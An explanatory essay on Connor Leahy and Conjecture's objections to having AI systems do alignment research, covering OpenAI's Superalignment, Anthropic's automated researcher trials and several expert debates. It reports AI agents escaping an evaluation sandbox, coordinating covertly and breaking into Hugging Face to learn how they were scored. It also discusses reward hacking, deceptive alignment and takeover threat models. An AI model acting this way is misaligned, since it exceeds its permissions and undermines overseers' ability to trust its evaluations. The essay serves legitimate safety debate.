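# Conjecture and Connor Leahy's critique of handing alignment to AI systems

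## What plan are Leahy and Conjecture objecting to?

Connor Leahy is an AI researcher and campaigner who led Conjecture, a London AI safety company, from 2022 until it began winding down in 2026. He and several colleagues there became persistent critics of the idea that AI systems should do much of the research needed to make more powerful AI safe. Leading AI companies have adopted versions of this idea. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced the best-known version in 2023 and called it Superalignment. The critics' main objection is that an AI able to do this research would itself be the danger.

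### Terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A chatbot that flatters people who wanted a straight answer is a mild failure of alignment, and a software agent that hides its actions from its supervisors is a worse one. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, as opposed to safer. Alignment and capabilities research overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model towards the answers they prefer, came out of alignment work and also made chatbots good enough to sell.

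Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the safety plan of Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. It describes a system at least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition, requiring it to surpass humans substantially in every capacity, including military ones. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers expect human extinction if companies build superintelligence with today's methods.

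Neither group thinks human-level ability is a natural limit for AI. This matters because the plan depends on a stage when AI is good enough to do alignment research and people can still follow what it is doing.

### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, then OpenAI's chief scientist and head of alignment, announced the programme in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer it. Existing methods, including human feedback, work only if a person can tell good behaviour from bad, and Sutskever and Leike did not expect people to be able to do that for systems much smarter than them. For example, a rater who cannot follow a long proof ends up rewarding whatever looks convincing.

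So OpenAI's staff would not try to align superintelligence by hand. They would align one system of roughly human ability, and that system would carry the work further:

1. Train an AI to do alignment research at about the level of a human researcher. Since people cannot grade many of the tasks involved, other AI systems would help them do it, an approach known as scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model extends what it learns from graded tasks to tasks that nobody can grade.
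2. Check the result. Automated tools would search the model's behaviour for signs of trouble, and its internal workings too. To find out whether those tools were any good, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the tools caught them.
3. Run the researcher at scale, using very large amounts of computing power.
4. Use it to align stronger systems in stages. The automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would help to align a more capable one again, and so on up to superintelligence.

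The host of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, summarized the plan more briefly as building a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem. The plan depends heavily on that researcher being trustworthy, so people still have to align the first system and know that they have succeeded before relying on its research.

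OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by the date of the announcement, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share of the company's total would shrink as OpenAI bought more. The deadline for solving the core technical problems was also four years, or mid-2027. Sutskever and Leike called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said they would count the problem as solved only when they had evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. If they fell short of high confidence, they hoped their findings would still let others plan accordingly.

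The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had become a lower priority than new products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

### What the companies plan now

Leike took the plan with him to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He now leads its Alignment Science team, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argued that his team needs a model that is as good as its own members at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. The team would then not need to align superintelligence directly. He expects researchers to be able to supervise such a model, because alignment is their speciality and they can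 understand the work of a human-level alignment researcher. He adds that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too. This argument does not cover how long the work would take, and Leike concedes that time may be short once AI research is increasingly automated.

Leike's optimism rests partly on what Claude was already doing. Over 2025 it went from writing little of his team's research code to writing almost all of it, and it took over most of the work of reading transcripts for signs of bad behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Leike reports little progress on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear measure of success, despite a good part of a year's work on supervising them. He doubts that this blocks the plan, since researchers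 have found ways to quantify several areas of alignment, and a model can work to raise a score.

Anthropic has since tried this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on a scaled-down version of the supervision problem. A weak model teaches a stronger one, standing in for people who must one day supervise something smarter than they are. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it could have with correct answers to learn from. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. The winning method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The researchers also stressed that they had picked a problem unusually well suited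 to automation, and that human oversight "remains essential".

In a broader trial in August 2026, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, such as deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. Depending on the failure, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on public tests. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the closest anyone has come so far to the last step of the Superalignment plan, in which a weaker AI aligns a stronger one. Anthropic's researchers write that they might want Claude to align its successors directly once it is better at alignment research than the best human researchers.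 However, the two models in the study are close in ability, and people can still understand most of what either of them does. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an article for the research group Forethought, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: running experiments, the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, and the direct work of making a particular system better aligned. Anthropic's Claude agents ran experiments and did direct work. People had already supplied the measures, and Cotton-Barratt thinks designing measures is often the hardest part of experimental alignment research.

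Google DeepMind describes a smaller role for AI. Shah and colleagues contrast their approach with OpenAI's, saying they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, "rather than as the primary aim". Even so, their plan uses AI throughout. For answers that no person could judge unaided, for instance, they would have two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. They also say that AI may have to take on more of the safety work if AI progress accelerates sharply, and that their approach can be adapted to building an AI that does safety research. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later.

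In practice, the laboratory has moved closer to the others. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to the 2025 paper for the overall vision. But their team has changed course. It used to concentrate on methods that might scale to superintelligence and avoid the everyday alignment of Gemini, Google's main family of models. One reason they give for the change is that near-future Gemini models might themselves drive AI research, and would then be the models that have to be aligned. This is close to Leike's reasoning, though the team started from a more cautious position.

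### Why hand the work over at all?

The best argument for the plan is that the work may be too large and too urgent for people alone. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in several fields, including AI. If that happens to capabilities research while alignment teams refuse AI help and keep working at human speed, safety work would fall further behind with each new model. Shah and colleagues describe the same possibility as a runaway feedback loop, in which automated research produces more and better AI systems, which automate more research, and people have very little calendar time to notice problems and respond.

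The plan can also help even if it only partly works. Leike points out that automating the engineering would let his team get far more done even if models never become good at judging which questions deserve attention, because the team now spends only a small part of its time on such judgements. The labour is also cheap, since the April experiment cost about $22 for each hour an agent worked.

An interview with Paul Christiano in November 2026 made it clearer how much now depends on this hope. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback when he led alignment at OpenAI, whose board he has recently joined. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better grading of models' work will help for the next few generations, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting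 people control superintelligence. Patel says the remaining hope is that AI systems will find the answer themselves during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability as AI takes over AI research.

Christiano does not promote the idea. Speaking for himself and not for OpenAI, he told Patel that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down, and that people would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point during a rapid rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers go as fast as they can, and that he wants them to pause algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

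The argument from urgency explains why a company that means to keep building would want AI to help with safety, but it gives no grounds for thinking the help will be good enough. It also takes the speed of development as fixed, which Anthropic itself no longer does. In its roadmap, the company promises, by January 2027, either a set of options for governments that want to influence the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one. Anthropic's own alignment planning is also unsettled. According to the same roadmap, in October 2026 it retired its alignment goal, which concerned keeping Claude's behaviour in line with a published constitution, while it considers which goals would be most effective. Leahy and his colleagues share the alarm about speed and conclude from it that companies should not build superintelligence at all.

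### The critics

Leahy came to AI safety from building large language models. In 2019, as a student, he built a system in his dormitory room to train a model similar to GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first declined to release in full. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a collective that set out to reproduce GPT-3 and give the result away. Its GPT-J-6B, released in June 2021, was then the world's largest open model of its type.

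Leahy co-founded Conjecture in March 2022 and ran it as chief executive. Its stated mission was to scale up applied alignment research. The company later proposed cognitive emulation as an alternative to the big laboratories' methods. This approach would build AI from parts that reason in human-like steps that people can inspect. Leahy already doubted training on human feedback. In early 2023 he compared it to putting a smiling mask on a system that remained alien underneath and grew no less alien as it became more powerful. That spring he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and in November he spoke at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human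 extinction from superintelligence, as its US director. He now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In December 2022, half a year before OpenAI announced Superalignment, Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded Conjecture with Leahy, debated Christiano in writing about the prospects for alignment. Alfour was pessimistic because he thought companies were racing each other to the bottom, the problem was hard in ways people deal with badly, and there was little time left to get better at it.

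In 2024 Leahy and Alfour published *The Compendium* online with Chris Scammell, Adam Shimi and Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI. It explains at length, for readers with no technical background, why the five believe the race to AGI threatens human extinction, who is driving the race, and what citizens and governments could do to stop it. The proposals it rejects include the companies' hope that AI will solve alignment for them.

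## Would an AI able to do alignment research already be dangerous?

Leahy thinks so, and he has made the case in pieces, in debates and interviews from 2022 onwards and in an essay in April 2026. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Good alignment research takes general research skill. A system has to form hypotheses, write and debug code, design experiments and notice when a result is misleading.
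2. The same skill is useful for building more capable AI, and for gaining power by, for example, breaking into computers or making money.
3. A system able to do the research could therefore do serious harm, so its developers have to be able to trust it before they use it. But the research was supposed to be what made such systems trustworthy.

The third step came up in December 2022, when Leahy debated Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's later safety plan. Shah hoped that people could align a system with an IQ of, say, 150, which would then have the motive and the ability to keep its successors aligned. Leahy agreed that a system known to be that well aligned would solve the problem, but he did not know how anyone could make one or tell whether they had succeeded. Shah also said that most of the work was in aligning that first system. Leahy estimated a 90% chance that AI gets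 out of control and causes extinction or something similar, while Shah thought this less likely than not.

In a June 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, Leahy imagined a thousand copies of an AI no cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann and with no conscience. He thought they could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. The number matters because the appeal of an automated researcher is that a company can run thousands of copies.

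The April 2026 essay adds a danger that would remain even if the AI researcher were perfectly honest. To build a superintelligence they can control, developers must learn a great deal about intelligence and how to build it. Leahy argues that an unsafe superintelligence is "vastly easier to build" and lies on the same technical path, so the project will learn how to build the unsafe kind first. Someone might then build it by accident, leave and build it elsewhere, or work out how to build it from the project's papers.

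### Is there a safe window?

Defenders of the plan hope for a period when AI can do alignment research but cannot yet take control. In a 2023 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Jan Leike whether models able to help with alignment would also be good enough at capabilities research to set off an explosion in what AI can do. Leike's general position was that people only have to align the next generation of models, which he called a substantially easier problem.

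In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (22 November 2024), Leahy accepted that people could in principle solve alignment step by step if they stopped after each new model until they understood it completely. He did not think this was realistic. He said the companies instead take the largest steps they think they can get away with, as often as they can. He compared this to making explosives, where you have to survive every experiment.

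*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) defends the window in more detail. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to take control from people could also do alignment research as well as the top human experts, because a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself at some point. So before any loss of control, someone would probably have had an AI good enough to do the research, at least for a while.

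Leahy claims that an AI that is a capable researcher would be dangerous, and Carlsmith claims the converse. If both are right, AI gains the two abilities at the same time, and there is no window in which it can do alignment research but could not take control. Let *r* be the level of ability at which AI can do top-level alignment research, and *d* the level at which it could take control. Carlsmith's claim implies *r* ≤ *d*, but a window exists only if *r* < *d*. Its length is (*d* − *r*) divided by the speed at which AI is improving. That speed is likely to rise when the window opens, because an AI at level *r* can probably do capabilities research too. If research went ten times faster, a gap that human researchers would take two years to cross would last about ten weeks.

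Carlsmith does not assume that people would use the window well. He looks most closely at the case where AIs could do the research but people fail to get it out of them safely, perhaps because the AIs are secretly working against them. He also considers running out of time an extremely serious risk, and wants developers to hold back capabilities so that the research has time to produce results. But he sees no need for people to give up supervision when they start using such a system. They could keep evaluating its work and step in when something looked wrong, provided they can recognize problems.

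Leahy and Shah had already disagreed in 2022 about how long it would take to get from a model without consistent goals to one coherent enough to end the world. Shah thought it would take at least a year, and he hoped that by then trained teams with AI tools would be watching for the change and correcting it. Leahy expected less than a year, and said that even a year was short. He also objected that Shah's story left all the difficulty to the future, since it relied on tools that nobody yet knew how to build.

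Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' alignment plans might work. But according to Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human level to well beyond it. He thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

Leahy has described something like a safe window. In the June 2023 interview he said a laboratory might build a system that does what its users tell it to do. If its users followed a long safety manual, the system could greatly speed up science, including alignment research. He would protect it with the kind of security that states use for their secrets, and use it to work out how to build a properly aligned system. But he also thought it would kill everyone if somebody ran it in a loop and told it to invent nanotechnology.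 He therefore objects to getting research skill from a general agent whose limits nobody knows, not to research skill in every form. Conjecture's cognitive emulation was meant to supply that skill in another way.

### Do the skills arrive together?

The first two premises treat research skill as a single thing that a system either has or lacks, but the skills of AI systems in 2026 are much more uneven. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of what quantum computers can do faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Its operators then had it work on related open problems, and it improved the original result twice in the process.

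Systems like this one are better than nearly all human researchers at something very hard, and people have not lost control of AI as a result. One reason may be that these systems are still bad at other things. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that this limits what they can do at work. Such a model might do excellent research on a well-defined problem and still be poor at carrying out a long campaign against developers who kept changing their defences.

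Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People remained in control throughout. This is good evidence against the strongest version of Leahy's claim, that any AI able to do a serious share of the research would already have escaped its developers. It is weaker evidence about the system Leike wants, which would be as good as his own team, because Claude was working under human supervision and the estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models.

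The same figure supports the second premise. In the summer of 2026, Claude was running alignment experiments and also leading a growing part of Anthropic's ordinary AI research. Anthropic did not need separate systems for safety and capabilities, and a much better AI alignment researcher would very likely also be useful for making AI more powerful.

Uneven skills could also make things worse. Carlsmith points out that many tasks in capabilities research can be judged by whether a number went up. Alignment research has some of these too, but it also includes conceptual work that people can judge only by thinking about it, and Leike reported little progress in supervising such work. Because companies find it easiest to train AI on tasks they can score, AI may become very good at capabilities research and hacking while it is still mediocre at the parts of alignment research that matter most.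 Some of the abilities that make up *d* would then come before *r*, narrowing the window.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

On 26 August, *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026) summarised a video in which Leahy discussed the incident. Leahy said the AI was struggling with a test and apparently concluded that stealing the answers from another company would be easier. He emphasised how skilled the attack was, saying Hugging Face at first suspected a foreign state. He also said several agents had left each other notes on an internal message board and worked together over days and weeks.

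METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August, which found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. So Leahy was right about the cooperation and may even have understated it. But METR disagreed with him about the motive, finding that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answer keys.

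The difference is small if the only concern is whether agents will attack an outside company to do better on a test, since they did so in both accounts. Both also fit Leahy's claim that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for success, produces systems that will lie, cheat and exploit any loophole to get the reward. Neither account shows agents seeking power for its own sake or trying to free themselves from human control permanently. Leahy's central claim, in Ashby's summary, is that superintelligence is "an adversary" and not a weapon or a tool. The break-in shows only that AI agents acted against people's interests in pursuit of a score, which falls short of that claim.

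For automated alignment research, though, METR's account is arguably more worrying. Stolen answers help an agent cheat on one test, but an agent that learns how its work is scored can look good on every task scored the same way without doing the work properly. An automated alignment researcher would be evaluated all the time, and its developers would rely on those evaluations to decide whether to trust it.

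The setting limits how much anyone should conclude from this. OpenAI was testing these agents on hacking, so they were already doing the sort of thing that went wrong, and within weeks METR had reconstructed much of what they did. Still, agents that could not replace Leike's team could already escape an environment their developers believed was closed and coordinate in large numbers without permission. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI would become a useful researcher well before it became dangerous.

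### What if a company keeps 5% of its effort on alignment?

Another reply is that AI will speed up capabilities research but can also speed up alignment research. If both speed up by the same amount, alignment should be no further behind than before.

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, 50 on alignment and 950 on capabilities, and produces a new generation of models every year. Each generation gets 50 researcher-years of alignment work. AI then multiplies everybody's output by ten, and the company keeps 5% of its researchers on alignment. It now does the equivalent of 500 researcher-years of alignment work a year. But if capabilities research is also ten times faster, a new generation arrives about every five weeks, and each one still gets 500 × 0.1 = 50 researcher-years.

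The result changes if AI helps one side more than the other:

| Case | Alignment speed-up | Capabilities speed-up | Time between generations | Alignment researcher-years per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1× | 1× | 12 months | 50 |
| AI helps both equally | 10× | 10× | 5 weeks | 50 |
| Lack of computing power slows capabilities | 10× | 4× | 3 months | 125 |
| Difficulty of checking slows alignment | 3× | 10× | 5 weeks | 15 |

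In the third case, the hopeful one, plentiful cheap AI labour might help alignment more than capabilities, because capabilities research needs enormous training runs and a lot of alignment research does not. Some alignment research does need a lot of computing power, though. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, wrote that finding all the features in one of its Claude models would take much more computing power than training the model had. In the fourth case the company would have to raise alignment's share to about 15% just to get back to 50 researcher-years per generation.

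Even an equal speed-up helps if part of the alignment problem has a fixed size, because the company finishes that part in a tenth of the time. In the June 2023 interview, Leahy guessed that the world's best physicists could work out in about ten years how neural networks function. At ten times the speed, that would take one year, although in the example the company would also produce ten more generations of models in that year.

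Anything that happens at human speed falls behind when a new generation arrives every five weeks instead of every year. A month-long safety review used to take up a twelfth of the time between generations, and now it takes up most of it. Governments also have less time to respond to each generation. If more capable models are harder to align, 50 researcher-years of work improves safety less each time.

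Moving people or AI systems from capabilities to alignment makes far more difference. If the company in the second case put half of its effort into alignment, capabilities research would slow down and each generation would get about 950 researcher-years of alignment work, 19 times as much. So steering AI labour towards safety is possible and could have a very large effect. But nearly all of the gain per generation comes from the company changing its priorities, which it could do today with its existing researchers.

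### Would companies steer it that way?

AI companies put most of their human researchers on capabilities, and it is not obvious why they would treat human-level AI differently. They might say that today's models are not very dangerous and that they will change their priorities when models become so. But by then a competitor may be only a few months behind, and staying ahead will be as tempting as it is now.

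Companies have a commercial reason to do some alignment work, since nobody wants to buy an agent that ignores instructions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leahy accepted that this work produces better products and said he used them, but he thought it came nowhere near the reliability that a superintelligence would need. Customers also press companies mainly about failures they can see, and they would have little to complain about if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so.

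In the same interview, Leahy described the race as a systemic problem. Each company has an incentive to keep going, and people who worry enough to stop tend to leave, so those who worry less make the decisions. He did not think this excused anyone. He said that if he ran one of these companies, he would tell the president that he could not stop alone and needed help stopping everybody.

Leahy's 2026 essay makes this a condition for working on safe superintelligence at all. A project would need almost perfect secrecy, a technical approach so different that it taught nobody how to build the unsafe kind, or a global ban already in force. He thinks that only the ban is realistic and that it has to come first.

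One possible answer is that the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had far more computing power and used some of it for defence. This defence might work against a stolen or leaked system running on a few machines. The answer is less convincing if the unsafe system appears inside a leading company, where it would have a lot of computing power from the start. If no safe superintelligence existed yet, people under intense pressure would have to build one strong enough to beat the unsafe system, and they could succeed only if that system gained power slowly and could not sabotage its rivals.

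Some industry leaders have since moved towards part of Leahy's position. Clark reports on a 2026 statement whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This resembles the appeal for help that Leahy wanted in 2024, except that the signatories are asking for the means to slow down, not for anyone to make them stop.

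## Could people check alignment research done by AI?

An AI that does alignment research could be wrong even if it is harmless, so if a company relies on one to work out how to align a superintelligence, somebody has to judge the results before the company acts on them. Leahy and his co-authors doubt that people could do this in the time available. This objection would hold even if they were wrong that an AI capable of such research is dangerous in itself.

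### How big is the problem?

The doubt starts from how developers make modern AI, which Leahy described as "grown" in the Future of Life Institute interview. Programmers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its output scores well. Nobody chooses those numbers, and mostly nobody knows what any one of them does. When a model misbehaves, its developers usually train it some more and see whether the behaviour goes away, whereas in ordinary software a programmer can look for the faulty line.

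*The Compendium* calls these repairs whack-a-mole. It argues that human feedback and other kinds of fine-tuning teach a system not to show bad behaviour without fixing what causes it. There was some evidence for this when it was published. Three papers from late 2024 found that chat models which refused to explain how to do something harmful would do it once they had tools and were working as agents, though some of the more capable models were less prone to this.

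*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models have since become better aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's written specification. But this improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. Models are still sometimes dishonest and still engage in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. So the repairs do more than hide individual faults, but they are far from making models reliable enough for high-stakes uses.

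Leahy, Alfour and colleagues think that living alongside superintelligence would take Nobel-level breakthroughs, billions or trillions of dollars, and progress in fields that "resist scientific understanding". They include those fields because they define alignment very broadly. It includes finding out what people want, which gets much harder when whole countries and religions disagree. It also includes predicting what would happen if an AI acted on those wishes, which they say requires better science in every technical field.

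Leike asks much less of his automated researcher. He wants a model that does alignment research well and his team can trust. Developers might also avoid some of the harder questions by training AI to follow a constitution with procedures for settling disputes and making amendments. People could then keep disagreeing about values, as they do under national constitutions. Somebody would still have to establish that the AI was really following the constitution and that it would continue to as it became more powerful.

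Experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. *How hard a problem is alignment* argues that if it is about as hard as the Apollo programme, which cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, the world can afford to solve it and should put far more into safety research. If it is impossible, the paper says, the only rational course is to enforce a pause before anyone builds AGI or superintelligence. Some specialists are hopeful. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

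This disagreement complicates the companies' plan. People who have worked on alignment for years cannot agree on how much work is left, so they may not agree on whether an AI has finished it.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

*The Compendium* accepts that AI could do alignment research faster than people, but raises the concern that people would have to understand and confirm the results. It compares this to "a group of preschoolers reviewing the work of a million Einsteins", and expects that checking a single breakthrough would take years, even if that was quicker than making it. It also says AI could go from about as smart as humanity to beyond every human scientific frontier in weeks or months. If both estimates are right, reviewers would still be checking the first result long after the AI that produced it was obsolete.

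Leike argues that judging research is generally easier than producing it. This is true of many kinds of work. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, and a referee may need only a day to review a paper that took a year to produce. If alignment research is like this, a small team could direct a very large amount of AI labour even if it couldn't do all of the work itself.

The comparison with preschoolers also assumes an enormous gap between reviewer and researcher. Leike wants to start with an AI of about human level, so his reviewers would be more like good scientists checking the work of slightly better ones. Unlike a journal's reviewers, they could also read the researcher's working, rerun it from any point, and put the researcher in staged situations to see how it behaved. The comparison fits better later in the plan, when aligned systems align more capable ones and people have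 to rely on AI to review AI.

Leike's principle also holds better for some types of research than for others. People can use experiments or proofs to check some research, but not the conceptual work that Carlsmith singles out. Suppose an AI builds a lie detector for language models. Researchers can plant 1,000 lies and count how many it catches. If the AI proves a theorem about the detector, a proof-checking program can check a formal version line by line, even if no person can follow it. But neither test shows that the planted lies resemble those a model would tell for its own reasons, or that the theorem's assumptions are true of a real model. People have to settle those questions by thinking about them, which Carlsmith considers a "comparatively underpowered" way to evaluate anything.

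Unlike Sudoku solutions, answers to many alignment questions are harder to check than to produce. Similarly, a philosopher can write an argument in an afternoon that colleagues then dispute for decades. A company might have to decide one of these alignment questions before its next training run.

Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve the methods for judging everything else. He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, and expects people to do both, as they already do when they trust a paper partly because they know the laboratory. AI assistants can help a human judge find flaws in the research itself. He is unsure how much this can help, and thinks it would be hard to enable average workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to judge specialist research. To help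 people evaluate the process, AIs could run huge numbers of experiments on how training generalizes and on how to catch a model that is secretly working against its developers.

This is a sensible order of work, and it answers part of the objection, because better checking methods would let people rely on more of the AI's work. But it does not remove the conceptual step. To test a checking method on conceptual research, researchers need questions with known answers. They can use questions that experts have already settled, but they then have to judge whether success on those carries over to unsettled ones.

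### Would it help to read the model's internal workings?

If people could see how an AI reached its research conclusions, they would depend less on judging the conclusions themselves. This is one of the hopes behind interpretability research. In a 2023 talk at MIT, Leahy gave a technical and a political reason to doubt that such research would make AGI safe.

The technical reason is that an AGI would do much of its thinking outside its own network. It would interact with its surroundings, learn as it went along and store information elsewhere. To predict what it would do, people would need to understand those surroundings as well as the network. *The Compendium* similarly argues that even a complete neuroscience would not explain how a company works.

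The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 partly supports this. The OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board, and nobody could have discovered their plans by studying one model's weights. But METR was able to read the board. Thinking outside a network can be easier to follow than thinking inside it, if it is in a language people understand and they know where to look. Leahy's argument therefore counts most against plans that depend on interpretability alone.

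His political reason was that most discoveries in interpretability would go into making AI more capable, because companies have a strong incentive to use them that way and much less incentive to submit to the monitoring they also make possible. Conjecture's response was to design systems whose reasoning people could inspect from the start.

### What did Christiano and Alfour disagree about?

Christiano and Alfour's written debate in December 2022 is the most detailed exchange between Conjecture and a defender of using AI to supervise AI. Much of it was about whether alignment researchers can find out that they are wrong before it matters.

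Alfour thought people mostly could not check alignment research done by AI. He said people are bad at breaking a large abstract idea, such as intelligence or alignment, into manageable parts unless they have plenty of quantitative feedback, citing psychology, sociology and philosophy as examples. He added that people are also bad at building that feedback for abstract subjects, and at reaching agreement without it. He therefore took little comfort from spending on alignment. Christiano predicted that 5–50% of total investment would go to alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, and thought much of even that would be wasted because funders cannot tell good alignment work from bad.

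Christiano replied that researchers can study the important failures in the laboratory. He thought they could almost certainly produce reward hacking there and measure whether a remedy worked. He saw a better than even chance of studying deceptive alignment the same way, if it turned out to be a real problem. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can test it on models that are not yet dangerous. He wanted methods that have no particular reason to stop working when failure becomes catastrophic.

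Alfour expected methods to fail once models were used outside the laboratory. For example, a model with internet access could keep notes online, and a tool that looked for the model's beliefs in its weights would miss those notes. Leahy raised the same concern at MIT a few months later.

They then discussed supervision. In Christiano's simplified scheme, one AI proposes plans and a second helps people evaluate a random sample of them. The evaluations become the first AI's reward, so it learns to propose plans that people would approve of on reflection. The second AI can be part of the same model as the first, trained on the same data, so that it has access to the first AI's knowledge. Christiano said this could fail in two main ways. The evaluations might not be good enough, or the training might produce a deceptive model that earned high rewards until it had a chance to do something else.

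Alfour pointed out that the planner would eventually have to propose plans more complex and dangerous than anything in its training, and asked why anyone should trust the supervisor's judgement of those plans. Christiano asked why the planner could cope with the new situation if a supervisor with the same knowledge could not. Alfour suggested several ways a planner might gain new abilities, but Christiano did not think they explained why the supervisor would not keep up.

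Christiano had the stronger argument in this exchange if the two systems really do share what they know. That is a big assumption, and he said his own research was about cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor fails to use.

By the end, Alfour was mainly concerned that a well-aligned model would become part of a larger system, with tools and other models, that nobody had aligned. Christiano thought this only moved the difficulty elsewhere, because people would be judging the model's plans partly by their effect on later systems. But he agreed that a model with even pencil and paper can think in ways that the model alone cannot, and that such a system could deliberately take power from everyone without any representation of that fact inside the model.

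They also made different predictions about warning signs. Christiano expected laboratory demonstrations and failed attempts to seize power that would be alarming enough to persuade the leading companies. In his typical bad scenario, they would delay development by one or two years. Alfour thought nobody would find laboratory examples compelling, and in the real world an AI would not try anything until it expected to succeed. The Hugging Face agents attacked a real company long before any AI could have taken over, and people caught them. This fits Christiano's prediction better, although the agents were looking for information about a test, not trying to seize power.

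### What happened when Anthropic tried it?

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment with weak teachers and strong students, by Wen and colleagues, shows how well checking can work when there is a good measure. The score was:

(student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. The human researchers' score of 0.23 would then mean that the student answers 64.6% correctly, and the Claude agents' 0.97 would mean 79.4%. Because the experimenters had the right answers, they didn't need to understand the agents' methods to see that the agents had done better.

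They could also discover the limits of the result by testing the winning method in Anthropic's production training, where it gave no clear benefit. So the high score, though correct for the original setting, was a poor guide to how the method would perform in production. People who used the method to supervise a superintelligence would have no answer key for that setting, and might not find out in time that it had failed.

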